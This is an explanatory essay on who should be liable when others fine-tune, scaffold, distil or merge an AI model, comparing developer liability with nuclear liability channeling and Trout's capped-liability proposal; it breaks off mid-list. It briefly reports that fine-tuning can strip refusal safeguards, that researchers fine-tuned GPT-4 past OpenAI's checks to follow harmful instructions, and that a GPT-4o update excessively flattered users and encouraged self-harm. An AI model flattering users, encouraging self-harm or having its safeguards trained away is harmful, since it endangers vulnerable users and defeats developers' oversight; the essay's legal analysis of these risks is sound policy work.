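# Who should be liable when others make an AI model more capable: the original developer or the modifier

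## How a released model gains capabilities, and the liability rules that could apply

The original developer of an AI model is the company or person that trains the base model and publishes it or sells access to it. Other people often then train the model further, connect it to software tools or merge it with other models, and some remove its safeguards. A modifier is anyone other than the original developer who changes a model, or builds on it, in a way that alters what it can do. If the altered model helps a user cause serious harm, the victims may have claims against the developer, the modifiers and the user, and liability law determines which of them must pay.

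Courts have barely addressed who is liable when someone modifies another developer's model. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) surveyed American law and found little if any case law on companies that build general-purpose models. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an advocacy group sued OpenAI in September 2026 over a breach of the model-hosting site Hugging Face, but that suit concerns the company's own agents, not copies that someone else modified. The question arises most clearly with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, says it is unclear who should be held responsible when people modify such models for harmful purposes.

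### What other people can do to a model

A capability enhancement is a change after release that lets a model do something it could not do before, or could not do reliably. The main techniques are fine-tuning, scaffolding, distillation, merging and better prompting.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. For example, a hospital supplier might train a general model on a large collection of X-ray images. The new data set is usually far smaller than the original one, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) puts the typical cost at less than 1% of the cost of the original training. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. For example, a modifier can train a model to answer questions about chemical weapons that the developer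 had trained it to refuse. In that case the modifier may have added no knowledge, only uncovered what the model had already learned. A modifier may also weaken safeguards without knowing it. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

Scaffolding is software that gives a model tools, memory, planning steps or repeated attempts without changing its weights. Without scaffolding, a language model answers a question and stops. A simple scaffold gives the model a goal, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step (such as running a command or opening a web page), feeds back the result and repeats until the task is finished. This loop turns a model that produces text into an agent that acts on computers. Another kind of scaffold collects several candidate solutions and uses a second model to pick the best.

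In distillation, a modifier sends questions to a stronger "teacher" model and fine-tunes a "student" model on the questions and answers. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself surpass the best models, but it can spread their abilities, including those of models whose weights are private. It also makes it harder to identify a single original developer, because one company may have trained the student's base model and another the teacher, and the finished student contains none of the teacher's weights.

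Merging combines the weights of several trained models into one without further training. In the simplest form, the modifier averages each weight across the models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains why this works best for models fine-tuned from the same base. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance, and under standard assumptions the extra error from averaging two models grows at most with the square of the distance between them. Merged models have sometimes outperformed every model that went into them. A hobbyist can therefore merge models that other people published and produce an ability that nobody trained for.

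Better prompting changes only the text given to the model, for instance by telling it to work through a problem step by step. It requires the fewest resources of any technique and is the hardest to distinguish from ordinary use. Someone who just types a good prompt looks more like a user than a modifier.

Many modifiers combine these techniques. Williams and colleagues report over 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones. A finished product may have been altered several times in several countries, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable for a harm, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

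### What the original developer can see and stop

A developer that hosts its model runs it on its own computers and lets customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. Customers never hold the weights, so they cannot merge them with another model's. If the developer offers fine-tuning, it runs the training itself and can inspect the data, cap the amount of training or refuse the job. Prompts also pass through its systems, so it can log or block them.

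A developer can see only part of how a customer scaffolds its model. The scaffold runs on the customer's computers, so the developer sees the requests but not the program that sends them or what that program does with the answers. Distillation can look like heavy ordinary use. A developer that suspects distillation can slow or close the account, but cannot take back answers the customer has already saved.

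Even the stronger controls have gaps. Williams and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own interface to act on harmful instructions, using training data that evaded the checks. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that hosts can monitor customers and revoke access, but say hosts have only a narrow view of actual downstream use.

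Once the weights are open, the developer cannot reliably detect or stop any of the five techniques. Anyone with a copy can retrain it in private and delete whatever filters came with it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases, one hosted and one open-weight. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, its hosted model, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take down copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has saved the file still has it. Not every user needs the skill to remove safeguards, because, as Tse and colleagues observe, one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else.

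An open-weight developer therefore makes its most important choices before the weights are public: what to train on, how to test the model against deliberate tampering, and whether to release it in stages. Z.AI, for example, gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model first, then opened it to a wider group through its interface, and published the full weights last. A court deciding whether such a developer had been careful would have to look mostly at these choices.

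### The liability rules

Tort law is the branch of civil law under which injured people sue for compensation. In the United States it differs from state to state, though the basic concepts are widely shared.

Negligence is liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a driver who reads a text message, runs a red light and hits a cyclist must pay for the cyclist's injuries. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that the victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an actual injury. Choi expects the standard to be objective, so neither a hobbyist nor a paid expert could plead ignorance of a commonly used technique. The same standard would apply to a small fine-tuning firm and to the laboratory whose model it alters.

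Under strict liability, a party is liable for harm no matter how careful it was. Under the wild-animal rule in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, a tiger's owner is liable for a mauling even if the cage was sound. Courts also apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing and releasing the most powerful AI systems could conceivably count as such an activity, but they add that courts are slow to recognize new ones and usually decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable once a dangerous object has left its possession. An open-weight model leaves its developer's control on release, so strict liability for what others do with it would probably need a statute. Product liability, which mixes strict and fault-based standards, might also apply if courts came to treat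 AI models as products.

Under either standard, the victim must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the conduct was its proximate cause, meaning that the connection is close and foreseeable enough to justify liability. A driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg is liable for the broken leg, but not for burns the pedestrian suffers if lightning later strikes the hospital. Much of the argument about modified models would concern proximate cause. Choi thinks that a developer can argue unforeseeability more strongly when third parties have retrained the model and it behaves very differently from the original. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that AI companies themselves acknowledge the possibility of serious misuse, which makes it hard for them to call such misuse unforeseeable. Courts could accept either argument, and courts in different states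 will probably reach different conclusions.

When several parties are liable, another rule determines how much the victim can collect from each. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them. A pedestrian hurt by two careless drivers, only one of them insured, could collect everything from the insured driver. Under several liability, as *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* defines it, each defendant owes only its own share, so the pedestrian bears whatever the uninsured driver cannot pay. The choice between these rules can matter more than the finding of fault. The title of a guide by the law firm Kennedys, *The consequences of being even 1% liable when two or more defendants are at fault*, refers to the extreme case, in which a defendant with 1% of the responsibility can owe all of the damages.

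States use different rules. White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability By State* lists Alabama under joint and several liability, and Alaska and Arizona under several liability. In Texas, a defendant pays only its own share of the damages unless it is at least 50% responsible, according to the American Tort Reform Association's *Joint and Several Liability*. The American Law Institute, whose restatements summarise American law for judges, offers five alternative tracks instead of a single rule.

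Contribution lets a party that has paid the victim recover shares from the other liable parties. If two drivers injure a pedestrian and one pays in full, that driver can sue the other for his share. In most states, a statute governs contribution. Indemnity moves the entire loss from one party to another, often because a contract provides for it. For example, a shop that compensates a customer for an exploding kettle may recover the full amount from the manufacturer. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018) warns that contribution and indemnity are easy to confuse.

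### One case under four rules

In a hypothetical case, a developer worth $100 billion releases an open-weight model. A fine-tuner worth $5 million retrains it, and an agent builder worth $50 million adds scaffolding to the retrained model. A user with almost no money then causes $2 billion of harm with the resulting system. This example uses property damage because courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely economic loss.

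At the time of release, this harm had a 1% chance of occurring, so the expected harm was 0.01 × $2 billion, or $20 million. The 1% chance affects how much the parties had reason to spend on prevention beforehand. It does not reduce what the victims can claim, since courts compensate harm that has already happened.

Suppose a jury assigns 20% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the fine-tuner, 10% to the agent builder and 40% to the user. These shares are arbitrary, and another jury might choose quite different ones. Suppose also that each company can pay up to its full worth, and leave aside insurance and legal costs.

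| Rule | Developer pays | Fine-tuner pays | Agent builder pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, but the developer took reasonable care | $0 | $5 million | $50 million | $1,945 million |
| Negligence by all four, several liability | $400 million | $5 million | $50 million | $1,545 million |
| Negligence by all four, joint and several liability with contribution | $1,945 million | $5 million | $50 million | $0 |
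| Strict liability on the developer alone | $2,000 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under several liability, the fine-tuner owes $600 million and the agent builder owes $200 million, but neither has nearly enough money to pay. The Texas threshold would lead to the same payments here, because no party's share reaches 50%. If a court held that the retraining broke the chain of proximate cause, the developer would pay nothing even if it had been careless, and the victims would collect the same $55 million as in the top row.

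Indemnity from the modifiers would make little difference. Even if a licence required them to reimburse the developer in full, the developer would recover at most $55 million, which is all the modifiers have. An indemnity from the developer to the modifiers would matter much more, because victims could sue the fine-tuner and the developer's money would be available to pay the judgment.

The law could make the original developer pay for harm caused by a modified model regardless of who else contributed, much as the US Price-Anderson Act places the cost of a nuclear accident on the reactor's operator. It could also divide the cost according to what each party did. Intermediate rules would shift responsibility to a modifier once its changes are large enough. The choice depends on whether anyone can tell whose work created the hazard, who has the money to pay, whether liability would lead developers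 to make models harder to tamper with, and how it would affect open release.

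## How nuclear law puts liability on the reactor operator, and whether an AI developer is in the same position

In most countries with nuclear power, the company licensed to run a plant, called the operator, must pay for a reactor accident even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. Suppliers are companies that design the reactor or sell parts, fuel or services for it. Lawyers call it liability channeling when a rule puts all legal or financial responsibility for a kind of harm on one party, whoever else contributed. Some proposals for AI, such as Cristian Trout's, borrow the nuclear rule and put the original developer in the operator's place. But a developer that publishes a model for others to run looks at first more like a supplier, which nuclear law protects.

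### Why suppliers and insurers held back in the 1950s

Until 1954, the US government ran every nuclear facility in the country, so it was liable for any accident. Congress then allowed private companies to own and operate reactors. Abraham explains in *Nuclear Liability* that under ordinary tort law, the victims of an accident could have sued any of the companies involved, including the designers, contractors and manufacturers.

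These companies could not buy enough insurance to cover such claims. Insurers prefer to cover many similar risks with a long record of losses. A car insurer, for example, covers so many drivers that it can predict fairly well how many will crash. In the 1950s there were very few reactors and no useful accident record, and a single accident might have cost more than an insurer had. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes how insurers responded by forming pools to share the risk of each reactor. Even together, they could offer only $60 million.

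Utilities and suppliers told Congress that they would not go ahead without a limit on their liability. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), Chief Justice Burger of the US Supreme Court wrote that both groups had expressed a "categorical unwillingness" to do so. The companies stood to gain from a limit, which makes their testimony less reliable. A lower court did find that Duke Power, a utility, would probably be unable to finish and run two new plants without the law, but it relied largely on what company officials had told Congress.

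Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957 to make sure that accident victims could collect money and to remove the threat of enormous claims that kept private companies out of nuclear power. Operators of large reactors had to buy $60 million of insurance. The federal government promised up to $500 million more per accident, and the Act capped total liability at $560 million (about $5 billion in 2019 dollars). The protection extended to suppliers, so a manufacturer could sell a reactor without risking bankruptcy over an accident at a customer's plant.

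Congress later moved most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry. In 1975 it required the owners of all large reactors to contribute after a serious accident at any one of them, up to $5 million per reactor. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the owners' potential contributions reached $400 million. The available insurance had grown to $160 million, so together they equalled the $560 million cap, and the government no longer had to promise any money for large operating reactors.

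### How a claim works today

Suppose a badly made valve fails at an American nuclear plant, and radioactive material contaminates a farm ten miles away. The farmer can claim against the plant's operator without finding out who made the valve. If she sues the valve maker anyway, the operator's insurance and the industry's fund cover that claim too. Arceneaux and colleagues call this "omnibus" coverage because it protects anyone who may be legally liable, whatever their connection to the plant. At Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979, it protected the owners and the companies that supplied designs, engineering, maintenance and equipment. The farmer cannot claim on her own insurance, since American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

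A reactor operator's insurance can cover accidents caused by theft or sabotage, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. This is relevant to AI because the person who causes the harm may be acting maliciously. But the reactor operator also controls the fence, the guards and the control room.

What the farmer must prove depends on the size of the accident. If the NRC finds that a substantial amount of radiation has left the site and has caused, or will probably cause, substantial damage outside it, it declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The operator and everyone else under its coverage must then give up most of their legal defenses, which amounts to strict liability. The farmer has to show that she suffered an injury or property damage, how much money she lost, and that the escaped material caused the loss, but not that anyone was careless.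 The defendants cannot argue that she was careless herself. Nor can they argue that she sued too late, if she sued within three years of when she knew, or should have known, of the damage and its cause.

If an accident is not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the defendants keep their defenses, and state law provides most of the rules. The NRC decided that even Three Mile Island did not qualify. For these smaller accidents, most federal courts ask whether the plant exceeded federal limits on radiation doses.

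The money for claims comes from two layers. The first is the insurance that the operator must buy for each site, currently $500 million. The premium for a site with one reactor averaged about $1.1 million in 2025. If claims exceed $500 million, the owners of all large reactors in the country share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums because the owners pay them only after an accident. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer can provide about $15 billion. If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, the owners can owe another 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor. That brings the cap on liability to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

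The table applies these rules to four accidents. It ignores legal costs, which would use up some of the money. The smallest figure is what insurers paid in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, and the $2 billion figure is the harm in the earlier AI example.

| Total claims | The site's insurance pays | Each of the 95 reactors pays | Left above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million | $71 million | $0 | $0 |
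| $2 billion | $500 million | $15.8 million | $0 |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | $0 |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | $33.7 billion |

The owner of the reactor that had the accident pays the same retrospective premium for it as for any other reactor in the industry. In the $10 billion case, that owner contributes $100 million and the owners of the other 94 reactors contribute $9.4 billion. The operator is liable to the victims, but the industry as a whole bears most of the cost of a large accident. A rule that made a single AI developer pay for all of a large loss would be considerably harsher.

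Victims might wait years for full payment. An owner cannot owe more than about $24.7 million per reactor a year, so a $100 million share would take a little over four years to collect. A federal court must also approve a plan for dividing the money before anyone can pay out more than 15% of it, partly so that enough remains for people whose illnesses appear later.

If claims exceed the cap, Congress has committed to decide whether to provide more, but the Act does not specify where that money would come from. No American accident has exceeded even the first layer. Arceneaux and colleagues collected plant owners' estimates of costs outside the plant for the most severe accidents, which ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion. They put the damage from the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant at more than $200 billion. The scheme would therefore cover most accidents in full but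 leave large losses from the worst ones uncovered. Critics call the cap a subsidy for that reason, while supporters reply that victims who relied on ordinary lawsuits might receive money later or not at all.

Price-Anderson's authority to protect newly licensed reactors expires on December 31, 2065, after Congress extended it by 40 years in 2024. Reactors that already have the protection keep it for as long as they operate.

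### Economic and legal channeling

The American system uses economic channeling, in which several parties can be held liable but one party's insurance or indemnity pays for all of them. The farmer could win a judgment against the valve maker, and the operator's coverage would pay it. Under legal channeling, only the designated party can be held liable, so the farmer's suit against the valve maker would fail no matter how careless the valve maker had been.

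The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 use legal channeling, which makes the operator alone strictly liable. According to the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023), this replaces part of ordinary state tort law, while the Price-Anderson Act operates on top of it.

The treaties also restrict recourse, the operator's right to recover what it has paid from others who contributed to the accident. Under the Paris Convention, an operator can recover only from a person who meant to cause damage or from a company that agreed to recourse in a contract (Faure 2016, *Attribution of Liability*). The Vienna Convention has similar terms. A careless valve maker therefore owes the operator nothing unless it agreed to recourse in a contract.

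Channeling does not have to restrict the liable party's right to recover money from others. A 1969 treaty on oil spills channels liability to the tanker's owner but lets the owner recover from third parties afterwards. Victims still have one obvious party to claim against, and a third party that helped cause the spill can end up paying.

The official reasons for legal channeling in the Paris Convention were to avoid complicated lawsuits over who was liable and to concentrate the available insurance on one party. If the operator and twenty suppliers each bought a policy for the same reactor, the same insurers might have to pay on all 21 policies after one accident, so they would offer less cover on each.

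Faure, drawing on historical work by Tom Vanden Borre, a Belgian specialist in nuclear law, thinks the real reason was commercial. Western Europe needed American reactor technology in the 1950s, and American suppliers refused to accept liability for accidents there. Early agreements required European operators to reimburse the suppliers for any claims, but the suppliers doubted that this was enough. In 1959 Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, published a report that recommended putting all liability on operators. The report argued that suppliers lose control of their goods after delivery, that they feared long trials, and that operators were better placed to obtain insurance. The treaties adopted the recommendation. Faure concludes that channeling mainly served the suppliers' interests. A rule with self-interested origins can still work well, but this history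 is a reason not to assume that channeling was designed to be the best way to prevent accidents.

The United States has since joined a third treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which took effect in 2015. It too requires legal channeling, but a special clause lets the United States keep its own system. Member countries contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, and a 2007 American law requires nuclear suppliers to pay the US contribution. Suppliers therefore do have to pay for accidents under American law, though only for a small part of the total. In 2025, the Department of Energy was still working on the formula for dividing the contribution among them.

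Economic channeling can leave contributors uneasy because people can still sue them. A Financial Times story, reposted by nuclear-news as *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), reported that fears about accident liability had held up Japanese lending for new reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. American officials had told the lenders verbally that they would not be liable, but had not put the promise in legal form. Omnibus coverage should protect a lender that loses in court, but these lenders evidently wanted more certainty.

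### Whether channeling makes suppliers less careful

Economists usually justify liability as a way to prevent accidents, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid it. Legal channeling takes this reason away from suppliers. A valve maker that no victim can sue gains less from an extra round of testing. Economic channeling also weakens the incentive, because a valve maker that loses in court does not pay the judgment.

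In *Compensating Nuclear Damage* (2008), Faure and Vanden Borre judge liability systems by whether both operators and suppliers face the social costs of the risks they create. In a later article, Faure points out that the best economic defence of channeling is a reason to make the operator liable, but does not justify releasing everyone else who could have reduced the risk. The defence is that the law should place costs on the party that can avoid the accident most cheaply, which may well be the operator. In *Channeling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator* (2010), Evelyne Ameye also questions channeling, asking whether nuclear architects and engineers should be liable too.

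Faure also doubts that channeling helps victims much. After a reactor accident, everyone already knows which plant it was and who runs it, so victims gain little from not having to find out who caused it. They also lose the right to sue anyone but the operator, whereas joint and several liability would let them sue whichever party had the money.

The Harvard report, as Abraham summarizes it, answered the worry about careless suppliers by arguing that operators will buy only from suppliers with the best reputations for safety and will have to keep their own standards high. An operator can also write recourse into its contracts, or insist on inspecting parts before it accepts them. When opponents of Price-Anderson argued that its liability cap encouraged irresponsibility, Burger replied that the government still reviewed every plant in detail before licensing it, and that a serious accident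 would probably cost the utility more than anyone else.

These replies are fairly convincing for reactors, because the buyers are expert companies that negotiate large contracts and stand to lose a very expensive plant if a part fails. The replies would be much weaker if the liable party had never met the protected parties. Severe accidents are too rare to show whether suppliers take more care under one rule than another, so data cannot easily settle the question.

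India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 made the operator liable to victims, but let the operator recover from a supplier if defective equipment or substandard services had caused the accident. Abraham says one reason for this clause was that suppliers were likely to have far greater resources than India's state-controlled operators. American and French reactor makers objected to the clause, and none of them signed a contract to build a reactor in India over the next 15 years. Disputes over price and financing also delayed their projects, so the clause was probably only part of the reason.

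In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the 2010 law with the SHANTI Act, which dropped the right of recourse for defective equipment. An Indian operator can now recover only if a written contract provides for it or if someone intended to cause the damage, much as under the Paris Convention. India's experience suggests that liability can keep suppliers out of a market, but because no accident ever tested the older clause, that experience doesn't show whether liability would have made their equipment safer.

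Legal channeling can protect a supplier completely, as the lawsuits after Fukushima show. General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi had supplied the reactors, and Tokyo Electric Power ran them. Japanese law makes only the operator liable. Several thousand people sued the three manufacturers anyway, arguing that this rule was unconstitutional. The Tokyo District Court rejected their suit in 2016, and their appeals failed.

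Others sued in American courts. In *Imamura v. General Electric* (2020), property owners and businesses from the Fukushima area claimed that GE had designed the reactors carelessly. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because they could seek compensation in Japan, even though they could not sue GE there. In *Cooper v. Tokyo Electric Power* (2020), American sailors who had joined the relief effort sued both the operator and GE. Another appeals court decided that GE could not be liable because Japanese law governed the claims against it. None of these courts decided whether GE's design had been careless. The damage was more than Tokyo Electric Power could pay for alone, so the Japanese government had to provide money.

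### Whether the developer or the modifier resembles the operator

Nuclear law channels liability away from the company that made the reactor and toward the company that runs it, whereas channeling AI liability to the original developer would place it on the maker. The AI proposal may still be right, but its supporters cannot rely on the nuclear precedent without explaining why the maker should be liable for AI.

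The best explanation available to supporters of developer liability is that nuclear law chose the operator for practical reasons, and that the same reasons favor holding the developer liable in AI. A reactor operator is large, easy to identify and able to get insurance. The same is usually true of a major AI developer, while a modifier may be a small company or an anonymous hobbyist. On this view, the modifier resembles the valve maker, one of many contributors whom victims should not have to track down. The Harvard report warned that victims might sue suppliers instead of operators because suppliers had more money. Supporters of developer liability can instead regard the developer's wealth as an advantage, as India did with its suppliers.

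The comparison with a reactor operator applies directly to a hosted model, because the developer both designs the model and runs it on its own computers, which makes it supplier and operator at once. The developer has less control over the model than a plant operator has over a reactor, but more than anyone else has over the model.

Open-weight models are much harder to fit into the comparison. The Harvard report excused suppliers because they lose control of their goods after delivery, and an open-weight developer has even less control than a reactor manufacturer, which knows where the plant is and may service it for years. In terms of control, the modifier looks more like the operator. But if the modifier republishes the altered model, it loses control too, and whoever runs the copy becomes the operator. Under a literal copy of the nuclear rule, the victims in the earlier example could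 then claim only from the user, who had almost no money.

Losing control of a product is a weaker excuse for an open-weight developer than for a reactor manufacturer. The manufacturer delivers to a buyer that has a licence, trained staff and government inspectors. The developer chooses to release its model to anyone who wants it, and nobody checks whether those people are competent. This supports holding the developer responsible for its decision to release the model. It gives less support to making the developer pay for everything that anyone later does with the model, including changes that the developer could not have foreseen.

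#### Licensing

The Paris Convention defines an operator as the person that the public authorities have designated or recognised as the operator of an installation. "Operator" is therefore a legal status that a government confers before the plant starts running. In the United States, the operator of a large reactor must also show that it has the required insurance. By contrast, nobody in the United States needs a licence to fine-tune an open-weight model or run one at home.

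A legislature could designate the original developer as the "operator" of every copy of its model, but the developer would then be liable for what happens on computers that neither it nor any inspector can access. Burger relied on the government's close supervision of each plant when he defended the liability cap. If modifiers are not licensed or inspected, the threat of a lawsuit may be one of the few legal pressures on them to be careful, and full channeling would remove it.

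#### Numbers and contracts

The nuclear scheme works partly because it covers a small, known set of reactors. The government can list all 95 and send each owner a bill. A similar scheme might be feasible for the leading AI developers, who are also few, but it would not be feasible for modifiers, given the hundreds of thousands of models on Hugging Face. In this respect, the developer resembles the reactor operator more than the modifier does.

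A reactor operator chooses its suppliers, pays them and can refuse a bad part, so its contracts let it pass on some of the pressure that liability puts on it. A developer that hosts its model has similar power over its customers, but an open-weight developer cannot choose who modifies its model. The Harvard report answers the worry about careless suppliers by arguing that operators will pick safe ones. That argument fails for open-weight models. This is probably the most serious weakness in the nuclear comparison, because modifiers protected from liability could be careless without losing the developer's business.

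The weakness matters less if modifiers would not respond to liability anyway. A hobbyist with $2,000 in the bank cannot pay a large judgment and may never think about one. But a company worth $50 million that builds products on someone else's model has a lot to lose, so shielding it completely would remove a useful incentive.

#### Tracing the harm

After a reactor accident, the source is easy to find, but individual injuries can be hard to trace to it. Many people develop cancer for other reasons, and an illness may appear decades after the exposure. In 1990, a presidential commission on nuclear accidents considered making a small payment to everyone exposed, but rejected this as a general solution because people who never fell ill would get a windfall and people who did would get too little.

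AI harms may often be easy to notice but hard to trace to whoever is responsible. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, the hospital knows immediately, but it may not know which model the agent used, who had altered it or which alteration mattered. Finding the responsible party could take years, so Faure's objection that channeling saves victims little effort is weaker for AI than for nuclear power. Channeling liability to the original developer would spare victims from working out what each modifier contributed, but they would still have to identify the base model, which merging and distillation can make difficult.

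#### What each side gets

The 1957 Price-Anderson Act was also a bargain in which companies accepted insurance requirements and, after 1966, gave up most of their defenses in the worst accidents, in exchange for a cap on liability. They had said they would not build reactors without one. AI developers are already releasing models without a cap, so Congress has less reason to offer them one. Making developers pay for harm caused by strangers' modifications would increase their liability, whereas Price-Anderson reduced it for almost everyone involved.

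A country can channel liability to the nuclear operator without capping it. Faure and Vanden Borre note that Germany, Switzerland and Japan all make operators' liability unlimited. But Fukushima showed that unlimited liability provides only as much compensation as the liable company can pay. A proposal that borrows only channeling from nuclear law, without the cap, compulsory insurance or contributions from the rest of the industry, would resemble the Japanese rule more than the American one.

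For open-weight models, the oil-spill treaty may be a better starting point than either nuclear system. The developer would pay the victims first, as a tanker's owner does, and could then recover money from any modifier that contributed to the harm. Victims would not have to work out who did what, and modifiers with money would still have a reason to be careful. The developer would still bear most of a large loss if the modifiers had too little money to reimburse it, like those in the earlier example.

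## The case for holding the original developer liable

Supporters of developer liability rely mainly on an economic argument. They think the law should place the cost of an accident on the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider, because that party will then weigh the cost of prevention against the full harm. They believe the original developer is nearly always the least-cost avoider for powerful AI models.

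### Why supporters choose the developer

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites several legal and economic studies that reach this conclusion. Companies that deploy a model can also prevent some harm, but less as models act more autonomously, and less still when the developer knows much more about the model than they do. As Trout describes them, though, these studies compare the developer with a company that operates the system, such as a hospital using a diagnostic tool. A fine-tuner that has changed a model's weights may know more than the original developer about what the altered model can do. The finding therefore applies better to hosted models and simple scaffolds than to heavy retraining.

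A developer that faces only part of the cost of harm may not buy safeguards that are worth their price. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of $2 billion in harm made the expected harm $20 million. Suppose the developer could have halved that chance by spending another $5 million on safeguards before release, cutting the expected harm by $10 million. Under several liability, with 20% of the fault, it expected to pay only 1% of $400 million, or $4 million. The safeguards would therefore have cost it more than they saved, even if they had cleared it of negligence completely. If it had been strictly liable for the full $2 billion, they would have cut its expected liability from $20 million to $10 million, so it would have had good reason to buy them.

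Joint and several liability for negligence could have the same effect. If the developer in the example skipped the safeguards, it would then expect to pay about $19 million, provided that victims could prove it had been careless. If it thought they would succeed only one time in five, its expected payment would fall to about $3.9 million, and it would skip the safeguards again. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, makes this practical argument for strict liability in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of model legislation. The company holds the evidence about how it designed and trained its model, so victims may never be able to prove negligence.

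All of this assumes that the developer can build safeguards that still work after others retrain the model. If no such safeguards exist, the developer can reduce the risk only through its decisions before release, including whether to publish the weights at all. Only the developer can make these decisions, and supporters can reply that these are the ones they most want to influence. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) also describes liability as a reason to find risks and build protections before release.

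Supporters also worry about contracts. The Future of Life Institute complains that the leading companies use them to push liability onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or repair the underlying model. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Mackenzie Arnold (2023) says small firms might accept such terms because the best models will be so desirable that a few developers can demand them. Neither source cites a particular contract, so it is hard to judge how common the practice is.

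### Trout's proposal

Trout, an independent researcher when the paper appeared, would make the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models liable for Critical AI Occurrences, the paper's term for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Trout leaves the exact definition open but suggests that lawmakers could base it on a monetary threshold, particular technical failures, the type of threat (such as a biological or chemical weapon) or the kind of target (such as a power grid). Ordinary law would continue to cover everything else.

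For these events, liability would be strict, exclusive and capped. Strict liability here means that the developer would give up most defenses based on its own care or the victim's conduct, though it could still argue that a victim wrongfully caused the event or failed to limit the damage afterwards. Exclusive liability means that victims could claim only from the developer, as under the legal channeling in the nuclear treaties.

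The paper does not discuss open-weight models or people who modify them, so applying its proposal to them requires inference. Read literally, Trout's proposal would make the original developer pay for a catastrophe caused by a retrained copy, and would release the fine-tuner from civil liability however careless it had been. It might even release a user who caused the harm on purpose. The Paris Convention lets a nuclear operator recover compensation from such a person, and a statute based on the proposal would presumably need a similar exception.

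Trout argues for exclusive liability because it reduces litigation and prevents insurers from having to cover the same catastrophe under several companies' policies. These reasons also applied to nuclear reactors, but they have little to do with whether a modifier could have prevented the harm.

#### Why the liability has a cap

Trout argues that every company's liability is already limited to the money it has, so a cap need not make developers more careless, even though they won't pay for losses above it. If the law sets the cap well above what developers are likely to be worth and requires them to carry insurance, victims should receive more than they would from an uninsured company with unlimited liability. Trout expects premiums to be prohibitive without a cap, because the possible losses are so large and uncertain.

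Trout also argues that raising the cap far above the paper's illustrative $200 billion would add little safety. Spending to prevent very rare and very large losses probably hardly rises as the potential liability rises. A company that could already lose $200 billion has every reason to adopt the precautions it knows about. If it could lose $400 billion, it would probably respond by developing or releasing less. Trout thinks this would be a loss because advanced AI may bring large benefits to people who never pay for it.

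This guess is plausible, but it could be wrong, and Trout offers no data for it. Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of causing $400 billion of harm, and a $15 million precaution would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by $20 million. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm would take the precaution. A developer whose liability was capped at $200 billion would not, because it would save only $10 million in expected liability. Trout's argument holds only if such precautions are uncommon.

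The argument is also weaker for open-weight models. Economists distinguish between taking more care in an activity and doing less of it, and Trout thinks a higher cap would affect only the second. But a developer can never recall weights once it publishes them, so holding back a dangerous model may be the most effective precaution available. In that case, reducing activity should be one of the law's aims.

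#### Why the developer must buy insurance

Trout would make insurance compulsory for four reasons.

- Even a large developer could not pay for a catastrophe from its own funds, so the threat of liability alone would not make it careful enough.
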